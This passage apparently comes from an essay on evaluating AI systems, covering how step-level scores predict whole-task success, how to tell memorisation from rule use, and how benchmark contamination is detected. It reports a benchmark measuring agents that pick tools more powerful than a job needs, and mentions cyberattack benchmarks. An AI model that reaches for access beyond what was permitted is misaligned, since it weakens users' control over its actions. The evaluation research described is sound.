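Language models show a similar gap even when nothing physical can go wrong. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model break 354 maths problems into intermediate steps. Six other models tried each step alone, and also tried the whole problem in three ways: without help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each task and passed if at least one was correct.

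Each model passed every step it was tested on in some problems but never solved the whole problem, even when it had all the intermediate answers. This happened in 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, and in 24% to 37% after Wang and colleagues removed problems with likely grading errors.

These percentages don't apply to maths problems in general, because the researchers picked problems on which one model solved the steps but failed the whole. They also left the final step out of the step tests, since its answer is the answer to the problem. So a model counted as solving every step had solved all but the last, which may have been hard. Some lists of steps also left out a necessary one.

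The researchers retested 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures to combine steps. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 16 of them at least once with the answers supplied, and five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, so the true share of such failures is probably lower than 24%.

In at least one clear case, a model passed the parts but failed the whole. Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps of a problem in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still got the full problem wrong all eight times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help, so the problem was solvable.

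### What FORTIS multiplies

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates its whole-task score as a product, which nobody checked against whole tasks. It tests whether agents use more power than a job requires, for example by choosing a tool that can change every file when the user wants to rename one. In the first stage, the agent picks a skill package from a library of 20 and should choose the least powerful one that will do the job. In the second stage, it receives the correct package and should pick tools that stay within the package's limits.

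Claude Opus 4.7 made exactly the right choice in 54.8% of cases in the first stage and 26.1% in the second. Li and colleagues multiply these to get a combined success rate of 14.3%, the highest of ten models. The lowest was 6.4%.

The two stages use different requests, so no agent did both parts of the same job. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the product assumes independence, but they wrongly call it an optimistic upper bound. The combined rate could be as high as 26.1% if an agent handles correctly in the first stage every request it handles correctly in the second, or as low as zero if its successes never overlap.

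The same requests may cause failures in both stages, because both were much harder when the request was ambiguous or a broader tool was more convenient. Suppose half of all requests are clear, with success rates of 90% and 50% in the two stages, and half are ambiguous, with rates of 20% and 2%. The averages are 55% and 26%, almost the same as for Opus 4.7, but the combined rate is about 23%, rather than the 14% obtained by multiplying the averages. But an agent that picks the wrong package in the first stage would carry that mistake into the second, and FORTIS doesn't test this. Finding the actual combined rate would require running both stages on the same requests.

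### A laboratory trial

The same problem arises when a model helps a person instead of acting alone. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

For a typical single task, however, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. If this gain were real and held at each of three tasks in a row, the product rule would predict that the model made success on the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). That would have raised 6.6% to about 18%.

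The trial can't show whether gains on the parts failed to produce a gain on the whole or never existed. The interval around the 1.4 estimate is wide and includes the possibility of no gain, and so few people in either group finished that the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% means little. An evaluator might have announced a large effect on the whole from the per-task estimate alone, or concluded from the completion rates alone that the models were useless. The trial is weak evidence for both claims, and newer models may help more.

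### Testing planning, handovers and recovery

A system may pass a test of every step and still fail the whole task because it can't choose and order the steps, start each step from where the last one ended, or notice and repair its own mistakes. Tests of the separate steps don't measure these abilities, because the evaluator does the planning, prepares the starting state and stops the run when the step is over.

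Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers, describes the same pattern in its cyberattack benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*. Models often do well at single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, then fail to put them in order, follow a branching plan or fix errors they have caused. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the operational risk. But this pattern implies that they overestimate it, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on single tasks suggest. Underestimates are more likely to occur because models can retry or find unexpected routes, as in the tests by AISI and by Højmark and colleagues.

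An evaluator can test planning by giving a system the whole task with and without a correct list of steps. Wang and colleagues did this with 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed. It solved 17 with the correct list and five with a list from a different problem, so the benefit came from the list's content rather than the suggestion to work in steps. It solved 15 when it received the intermediate answers as well as the correct list, so adding the answers did not help. On these problems, the model mostly lacked a plan. In a small trial with ten programming problems, the pass rate rose from 6.5% without help to 41.2% with the list, and to 88.8% when the model also received working code for the parts, so there it lacked both a plan and the ability to write some of the parts.

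The robot's success rate fell from 87% on prepared states to 43% on states it had reached by itself. When handovers show a drop like this, the evaluator should use the lower figure in the product. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state explicitly that testing on prepared states assumes the success rate measured there is at least as high as the rate at every point in real use, whatever has happened before. Their mathematical guarantees depend on this assumption, which the step tests can't confirm. For example, a prepared state may lack a clue that the system would have picked up earlier in a real run, and the system would then do better in the real run than in the test.

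Recovery is the easiest of the three to test deliberately. The evaluator can plant a mistake, such as an edit to Checkmk that breaks a second function, and record how often the agent notices it, how often it repairs it, and how much finished work it loses in doing so. These numbers go into the retry calculation. Varying the consequences of failure also helps. For instance, the evaluator can end a simulated attack as soon as the agent triggers an alarm.

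Evaluators still need to run the whole task sometimes, where it is safe, because that is the only check on the calculation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that several companies are already replacing isolated cyber challenges with longer attacks in realistic settings. Where the whole task is too dangerous to run, an evaluator can build a harmless task with the same number of steps and similar handovers between them, predict the result from the parts, and measure how far off the prediction is.

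## Telling rule use from memorisation by changing the task

An agent that passes the Checkmk repair may have traced the fault or remembered the published fix. An evaluator can often tell which by changing the task to use a new fault, because the two explanations predict different results there.

Jean Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, used invented words to test whether children were applying rules or recalling memorised forms. A child may have memorised "witches", but not "gutches", because Berko made up the word "gutch". She showed about 80 children aged four to seven a picture of a small creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two…". She judged their answers against those of 12 adults.

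| Plural | Kind of word | Children who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Real | 91% |
| Wugs | Invented | 91% |
| Kras | Invented | 79% |
| Tasses | Invented | 36% |
| Nizzes | Invented | 28% |

The children in Berko's study clearly had a rule for adding an *s* to new words. But Berko reports that 62% said "one tass, two tass" with great conviction, even though "tass" is "glass" with a different beginning. They seem to have memorised "glasses" as a word, while their own rule covered fewer cases than the adult one. Verbs showed the same pattern, with 73% of the children producing "melted" but only 33% producing "motted", from the made-up verb "mot".

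Berko also noticed that "wugs" is an easier test than the plural of "kra". English speakers never follow a *g* with a hissing *s* in the same syllable, so a child who knows only that the plural needs some kind of *s* will still correctly end "wugs" with a *z* sound. Either sound could follow "kra", so the child has to choose. The 79% score on "kra" is therefore better evidence of a rule than the 91% on "wug".

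### What each explanation predicts

A system that has only memorised outputs should do well on cases it has seen and no better than chance on new ones. A system that applies a general rule should do about equally well on both, apart from occasional errors.

*Partial rules* lie between full rules and memorisation. A system with a partial rule succeeds on some new cases and fails on others, and the failures have something in common, such as words that already end in a hissing sound. Systems can also treat a new case like similar ones they know. *Sensitivity to Inflectional Morphemes in the Absence of Meaning* cites later work showing that children are more likely to give an invented verb a regular ending if it resembles certain verbs they know. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* describes a version of Berko's test for language models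 with 30 invented words. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. This could mean that the models copy similar words, but having more text in a language also makes a rule easier to learn.

A system may also memorise some answers and work out the rest. Suppose it has memorised a share *m* of the old items and solves any other item with probability *r*. Then:

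Score on old items = m + (1 − m)r

Score on new items = r

The share of old items that a system has memorised is m = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score). A system that scores 78% on old items and 70% on new ones would have memorised about 27% of the old items (0.08/0.30). One that scores 97.5% and 95% would have memorised half. A small drop in score therefore doesn't rule out a lot of memorisation when a system can solve most items without memorising them. The formula assumes that the new items are as hard as the old ones and that the memorised items are typical of the old set.

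A comparison group can make the predictions more precise. *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* describes an experiment in which people learned sentences from one of two small invented languages. Only one language had a repeatable rule for fitting shorter sentences inside longer ones. If people just memorised the sentences, both groups should do equally badly on a still longer sentence. If they found the rule, the group whose language had it should do better.

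### Changing the surface and keeping the rule

The simplest way to change a task is to alter details that shouldn't matter. For the Checkmk repair, an evaluator could rename the functions and have the program monitor printers instead of network connections. An agent that traced the original fault should be able to trace the same fault in the altered program.

Two studies from 2024 did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In one, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the originals in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

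Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple then turned 100 of the original problems into templates, which they called GSM-Symbolic, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, but GPT-4o lost less than one point on average. Some versions also required harder arithmetic. In the paper's example template, the original total is 62 toys, while the new totals range from 100 to 500.

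In another variant, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem. One counting problem, for example, mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Even the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17.5 points. These errors show that the models lacked the sub-skill of ignoring irrelevant information, which the original problems never tested. They may not be a sign of memorisation, because pupils also learn that every number in a school problem is needed.

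A more recent study varied how familiar the task was. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 1,500 chess positions, each written as a line of text, and asked for the best move. The positions came in three groups of 500:

- **Familiar:** opening positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
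- **Less familiar:** positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side, and absent from the database.
- **Unfamiliar:** both kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed on random squares.

Good moves may be harder to find in an odd position, but the rules that make a move legal are always the same. Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider illegal moves their strongest evidence:

| Model | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, less familiar | Illegal moves, unfamiliar |
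|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The GPT rows use a different move notation from the other two, but the pattern is the same in both notations.)

The groups also differ in how often the player to move was in check, which was the case in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but only two of the 500 familiar ones. A player in check must deal with it at once, which rules out most normally legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and apparently in only 0.9% of those without one. Like the children who could say "wugs" but not "tasses", it seems to have learned most of the rule but not all of it. The other models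 made illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions even when there was no check. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 32.7% in the less familiar positions to 51.7%.

Claude's 72.0% also partly reflects the length of its answers. In 200 of the unfamiliar positions, it began with an explanation and hit the output limit, although the instructions asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Without the answers that hit the limit, its rate was 54.3%.

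The quality of the legal moves is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss on legal moves rose from 9 in familiar positions to 186 in unfamiliar ones, about 20 times as much. But Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess engine, also lost about 14 times as much in its worst group of positions as in its best. Mistakes probably lose more value in the random positions for any player. The engine is an imperfect control, since it learned by playing against itself and had probably seen few such positions either.

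Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each extra token of reasoning brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5's illegal moves are evidence against this, since more reasoning cut their rate in unfamiliar positions from 65.0% to 12.4%, a larger fall than in either of the other groups of positions.

Results of this kind also become outdated quickly. Pleiss and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments on which the best models scored below 1% when it was released in March 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

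### Changing the rule and keeping the surface

An evaluator can also change the correct answer while leaving the wording almost untouched. In the Checkmk example, new documentation could state that an empty list means the connection is down. An agent that reproduces the published repair would then be wrong.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. In other tasks, chess pieces started in different positions or a programming language counted from one instead of zero. The models did considerably worse under the changed rules but generally better than chance, which fits a partly learned rule, or a mixture of rule use and memorisation, better than memorisation alone. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions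 to check that the models had understood each change.

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a similar test that she ran with Martha Lewis. They asked questions such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?", but used alphabets that were reordered or made of other symbols. People did about as well as they did with the normal alphabet, whereas GPT models did substantially worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that a model could solve such problems if it could write and run code. If so, the model could probably work out the analogy but had trouble locating positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which is a different sub-skill.

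In Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, the task is so simple that difficulty should hardly matter. Two teams take five penalty shots each, and the model reads a commentary and says who won or whether it was a draw. Albright and colleagues tested 14 models on seven versions of the game, with 100 prompts for each. Some versions change only the surface, so they serve as a control for the versions that change the rule:

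| Version | What is different | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 96.4% |
| Ice cream | A hit earns an ice cream | 97.1% |
| Car | A hit earns a car | 96.3% |
| Switch | Teams shoot a net at a ball | 96.1% |
| Least | The lowest score wins | 95.2% |
| Missing | A miss scores a point | 90.7% |
| Missing and switch | Both changes | 90.3% |

The surface changes made almost no difference, but scoring the misses lowered performance by nearly six points. Most of that drop came from three of the 14 models. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes in any version. Both are from 2025, so the test is probably too easy for current models.

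If misses score instead of hits, the team that would have lost an ordinary game wins, and a draw stays a draw. When each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, about 25% of games end in a draw, so a model that counted perfectly but kept to the ordinary rule would score about 25%. Gemma 2 27B scored 81% on the ordinary game and 48% when misses counted. It may have fallen back on the ordinary rule a little over half the time, or it may just have made more counting errors. An evaluator could tell which by checking whether its wrong answers usually name the team that would have won under the ordinary rule.

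A model that followed the ordinary rule would also get 25% when the lowest score wins, but that change lowered the models' results by only about one point. A clash with ordinary football therefore does not fully explain the larger drop when misses score. Albright and colleagues found that models were less confident when they answered wrongly, and acknowledge that such errors could be due to chance rather than habits learned from the real world.

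### Holding out combinations of familiar elements

A system may handle every part of a task, but only in combinations it has already encountered. Teachers of children with language difficulties test for this problem with *matrix training*. They arrange two sets of words in a grid, teach some of the combinations and test the rest. Kohler and Malott (2014), in *Matrix Training and Verbal Generativity in Children with Autism*, connect the method to people's ability to produce and understand statements they have never heard before, which may be the most important feature of language.

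With five colours and five objects, there are 25 combinations. The teacher could teach the five on the diagonal and test the other 20:

| | Car | Boat | Cup | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Taught | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| **Blue** | Test | Taught | Test | Test | Test |
| **Green** | Test | Test | Taught | Test | Test |
| **Yellow** | Test | Test | Test | Taught | Test |
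| **White** | Test | Test | Test | Test | Taught |

A child who has memorised five phrases will name the five taught pictures and few of the others, while a child who combines the words by a rule will name nearly all 25. The errors can show what went wrong. If the child gets 16 of the 20 new pictures right and the four errors are all in the green row, the child probably hasn't learned "green". If the child calls a blue car a "red car", the child may be using "red car" as a single name for anything with wheels.

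If the words are new to the child and the teacher uses only the diagonal, "red" always appears with "car", so the child can't tell which word is the colour. Adding "red boat", "blue cup", "green hat" and "yellow ball" would solve this, because each shares a word with two of the diagonal phrases. The teacher would then teach nine combinations and have 16 left to test.

Pauwels, Ahearn and Cohen (2015), in *Recombinative Generalization of Tacts Through Matrix Training*, compared teaching with and without such overlap, using kitchen items and prepositions with three learners aged 13 to 20. In *Improving oral sentence production in children with cochlear implants*, children learned three of nine sentences and were tested on the other six. Diagonal teaching seemed to be enough for them to produce new sentences. However, all the sentences shared the same object, and according to the study, the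 conclusion needs more support and better control of which words the children already knew.

It helps to score the single words as well. *The Use of Self-Study and Matrix Training to Teach Sign Language* required learners to get every separate sign, every taught pair and every untaught pair right before moving on. If a learner can't sign "more cookie", the scores for "more" and "cookie" show whether the learner has trouble combining the signs or just doesn't know one of them.

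A language model has certainly read about red boats, so an evaluator can't test it with cars and colours. Invented elements are safer. For example, the evaluator could make up five file formats and five editing operations, show the agent worked examples of five pairings that use each format and each operation once, and ask for the other 20. Since the examples cover every format and operation, an agent that fails either hasn't understood an element or can't combine it with the others. Testing each format and operation separately would show which.

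### Testing the prerequisites of a task already passed

If a system passes a task by using a particular method, it should also pass tests of the skills that method requires. Failing one of these tests suggests that it got the answer some other way. Unlike the other changes, testing these skills doesn't require a new version of the task.

Berko also tested compound words. She asked the children why things had names such as "breakfast" and "Friday", which they already used correctly. Only 13% of their answers explained the parts of the word as an adult would. One child said that breakfast is the meal you have to eat fast when you rush to school, and another said that people eat fried fish on Friday. The children had learned each word whole and could use it correctly without understanding its parts, so understanding the parts was not a prerequisite for using the word.

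Mitchell notes that many young children can count before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities. A child who recites the numbers up to ten might not know whether five sweets are more than three.

Mitchell's group used the same idea to test reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on visual puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked solvers to state the rule in words. When the models produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Otherwise, the models gave a rule that didn't fit the examples, or one that fitted them but missed the intended idea. However, stating a rule is a separate sub-skill from applying it, just as people can speak a language well without being able to explain its grammar. A better test would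 add a puzzle on which the intended rule and the stated rule give different answers.

For Checkmk, the evaluator could ask an agent that has made the correct repair what the later check does with an empty list. If the agent can't say, it may have remembered the repair or found the change in the version history, so the evaluator should look at the record of the run before deciding. The table of paired results used for checking a task analysis also works here if the evaluator has enough repairs to fill it.

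### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that keep the same rules at every size. The puzzles included the Towers of Hanoi and a river crossing, in which pairs of people have to share a small boat under restrictions on who can be left with whom. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size they solved none. Near that point, they began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they had plenty left. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Towers of Hanoi made little difference.

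Later that month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen disputed that the models' failures on larger puzzles showed they had no general rule. A model with such a rule should be able to apply it at any size, but only if it has room to write out the answer. A puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the answer would be about 330,000 tokens long, and some of the models could write only 64,000. Some also stated that they were cutting the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models were marked as failing when they didn't solve it. In a small informal test, models did well on the 15-disk puzzle when they had to write a program to solve it instead of listing the moves.

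These objections undermine the results on the largest puzzles but not all of the others. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100 of 1,023, well before it reached any output limit. A model that had the rule could still fail this way. If it got each move right 99% of the time, it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average and complete all 1,023 about once in 30,000 attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* later showed that models could complete a 20-disk puzzle when the harness gave them the procedure and handled each move separately. The models in the earlier study may therefore have had the rule for choosing a move but been unable to keep applying it without slips.

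Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but it failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. But the puzzles also require different abilities, since a simple procedure gives every move in the Towers of Hanoi, while the river crossing takes some searching. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could retell the Towers of Hanoi as an unfamiliar story that needs the same 31 moves. If the model did much worse on the retold puzzle, the drop would be hard to explain by length or searching.

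### Controls

When changing a task lowers a model's score, the drop alone doesn't show which part of the change mattered. The classic lesson comes from Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. As Mitchell recounts, a commission concluded in 1904 that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither change made the sums harder, so the horse must have been reading people's expressions.

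The new version of a task should require as much work as the original. If the evaluator changes the numbers in a problem, they can keep the same number of digits or supply a calculator. For the chess study, the evaluator could compare familiar and unfamiliar positions that both contain a check.

Difficulty can also change by accident. When Albright and colleagues gave the models three worked examples, the average score fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. Some of this drop was expected, because they drew the questions for this condition from the half that models had found hardest. The harder questions can't explain the whole drop, because the reasoning models had answered every question correctly without the examples but made mistakes with them.

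A program that changes numbers at random will eventually produce a problem with an impossible quantity, such as 3.5 passengers, or a river-crossing puzzle with no solution. Evaluators should solve every variant before using it, preferably with a separate program, and check that the wording still allows only one answer.

**Human baselines.** People may also find the new version harder, or give answers the evaluator didn't expect. When Berko asked for the past tense of "gling", 75% of the adults said "glang" or "glung" instead of "glinged", so most of them would have failed a test that accepted only "glinged". Albright and colleagues assume that their games are easy for people, but did not test this. Pleiss and colleagues have no human results for their positions either, but they cite an experiment in which players detected a particular kind of check on boards that used letters instead of the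 usual symbols. The players were slower but made errors less than 1% of the time. This supports the idea that people follow the rules in unfamiliar conditions, though the task was much simpler than choosing a move.

A test needs enough variants because small drops in score are often noise. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 items will typically be off by about four points, so its scores on two such sets could easily differ by eight points by chance. Pairing each original with its variant reduces this problem. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, a model passes only the original in 24 and only the variant in 10. The drop is seven points, with a 95% interval of roughly one to 13, so it is probably real but could be very small. Fifty versions of one problem also provide much less information than 50 different problems.

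If these controls rule out the other explanations, a large drop is good evidence that the model relied on something specific to the original items. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on the variants. Once researchers publish a set of templates, a developer may, deliberately or not, train a model on thousands of versions generated from them. The model may then learn a rule that works only for those templates. To guard against this, evaluators can keep their templates private and introduce a different kind of change for each new model, such as a new rule for the penalty shoot-out once the version in which misses score is widely known. They can also search the training data for the items or study the model's internal workings.

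## Looking for memorisation in training data and inside the model

Besides changing the task, evaluators can look for memorisation in a model's training data and in the computation that produces its answers.

Contamination shows that a test item was in a model's training data, but not what the model learned from it. The model may have forgotten the item, memorised the answer, or learned from it how to solve that kind of problem.

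### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for each test item, usually by looking for runs of identical words. The evaluator can then compare the model's scores on items with and without a copy in the data. Higher scores on the copied items don't prove memorisation, because widely copied questions may also be easier.

Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models pieced together memories from passages that only partly overlapped. It also reviews studies in which removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorisation, so one copy is weaker evidence of memorisation than hundreds.

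Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so some search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They entered the start of each question into a search engine and read the extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained both the exact text of the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions.

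A flagged question may still be new to the model, since somebody could have posted it after training ended. If the correct answer is a single number or a common word, it may also appear in the extracts by chance. An unflagged question may have been in training data that the search engine doesn't cover.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about four percentage points. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4. So the estimate would be above zero even if the models did no better on the flagged questions than on the rest.

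### Restoring a hidden answer option

An evaluator can also test what a model remembers without access to any training data. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. Knowing the subject should not be enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. In a separate test, they hid the longest important word in the question. They gave both tests to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1:

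| What the model restored | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden option, word for word | 14.2% | 0% to 21.4% |
| At least half of the hidden option | 45.8% | 37.0% to 76.6% |
| The hidden question word | 47.4% | 0% to 62.1% |
| Either half the option or the question word | 72.5% | 66.1% to 76.6% |

The study's headline figure of 72.5% combines the two results most likely to be false alarms. Someone who has never seen the sentence "The American Civil War ended when General Lee ___ at Appomattox" can still fill in "surrendered". Half of a missing answer option is also often easy to guess, because the options in a question tend to share words.

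Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model memorised the question. If the three visible options are "both statements are true", "both are false" and "only the first is true", the model can infer that the fourth is "only the second is true".

Reddy and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, which almost never produces the right word. A better baseline would be the models' scores on new questions in the same style. If a model restored 40% of the hidden words in new questions and 47% in old ones, only the seven-point difference would suggest memorisation.

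DeepSeek-R1 restored at least half of the hidden option more often than any other model, but it never produced an exact match on either test. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it memorised the ideas in the questions but not their wording. A scoring problem seems more likely. The other five models restored the hidden word at least half the time, and DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of a separate set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Long answers in the wrong format could explain all of these results.

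### Corrupting the text

If a model has memorised a passage, a few changes may stop the model from continuing it correctly. On an unfamiliar passage, the model's performance should decline more gradually as the changes accumulate. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Learned or Memorized?* to test eight open code models on 19 benchmarks.

Djiré and colleagues made five increasingly altered versions of each item by paraphrasing written instructions or giving program variables random names. A careful programmer should be able to solve all the versions. Each model answered every version three times, and the researchers recorded the largest drop in performance from one version to the next, which they call the model's *sensitivity*.

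| Benchmark or task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| APPS (programming problems), StarCoder only | About 0.8 |
| Writing code, most models | Under 0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Defects4J (repairing Java programs) | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Other repair benchmarks | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| CVEFixes (detecting vulnerabilities) | Under 0.1 |

The StarCoder result is encouraging for the method, because Djiré and colleagues list APPS among that model's training data. They also list CodeContest, another of their benchmarks, but StarCoder showed no comparable peak on it. Either the model did not memorise CodeContest or the method failed to detect that it had.

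High sensitivity can also occur without memorisation. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a gap in knowledge, because a model that understands a problem poorly may succeed on one wording and fail on another. They report that every model was more sensitive when writing tests than when writing code, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Random variation also raises the sensitivity score, because the score is the largest of several drops in performance.

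Many researchers suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes had leaked into training data, so the low scores for these datasets were surprising. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models learned general patterns from the datasets. Less reassuringly, they add that a model may have seen so many copies of an item that it recognises even altered versions. A low score may also mean that the model did badly on the original item and so had little performance to lose.

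### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 500-problem repair benchmark that Shi, Yang and Chen used to test GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI found that models had been trained on some of the problems, which usually raises scores, and that many of the tests were faulty, which usually lowers them.

To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the published fix and tried different ways to get the other model to reveal it. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest examples, a further model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the information away. OpenAI reports that all the models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, but it gives no overall rate.

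The published examples differ in strength. Gan and colleagues discuss one definition of memorisation that requires the model to produce a passage from a much shorter prompt.

- **Gemini 3 Flash** produced the problem description and the fix when the only specific information it had was the problem's ID, which names the project and a number. This is strong evidence of memorisation.
- **GPT-5.2** reproduced a two-line fix after seeing part of the description. The fix makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. The description asked for something similar, so a good programmer could have guessed much of it.
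- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and the code below it exactly. However, the published fix deletes those lines, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy of the program. An agent attempting the repair would see them anyway.

OpenAI's other finding is about the tests that decide whether a repair is correct. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

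| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 found them hard. Nobody audited the other 362. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If an agent could pass none of those 82 without outside knowledge, its highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

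Exposure during training helps a model most on the flawed problems. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. An agent that writes a correct repair under another name fails, while one that remembers the published fix can pass. In another, the tests require an `edit_only` option. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling that a later version of the software had such an option. It may have learned this from the release notes without seeing the benchmark.

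If Luna already remembered some of the fixes in Shi, Yang and Chen's study, telling it where the fault was would have helped less than it would on new faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of recall. However, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

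### Tracing answers to training documents

Finding an item in the training data doesn't show whether it affected the model's answer. Researchers can study this with *influence functions*, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had carried more or less weight in training.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied this method to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning. The most influential documents for the factual questions often contained the answer. Those for the reasoning questions usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but many showed how to do that kind of problem, with a formula or a piece of code.

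This suggests that a model can answer both kinds of question correctly but in different ways. To recall a country's capital, it must have read that fact, but to calculate the slope of a line, it can draw on many worked examples with other numbers. An evaluator therefore need not discard a test item about slopes just because the training data contains worked examples of slopes.

The finding comes from simple problems and older models. Influence functions are also approximate, and Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed a document containing the answer to a reasoning question.

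### Grokking

Looking inside a model can show how it produces an answer even when its training data is unknown. The best-understood example is a small network that learned *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a 113-hour clock, numbered from 0 to 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

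The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late improvement on unseen cases *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network uses to add *a* and *b*:

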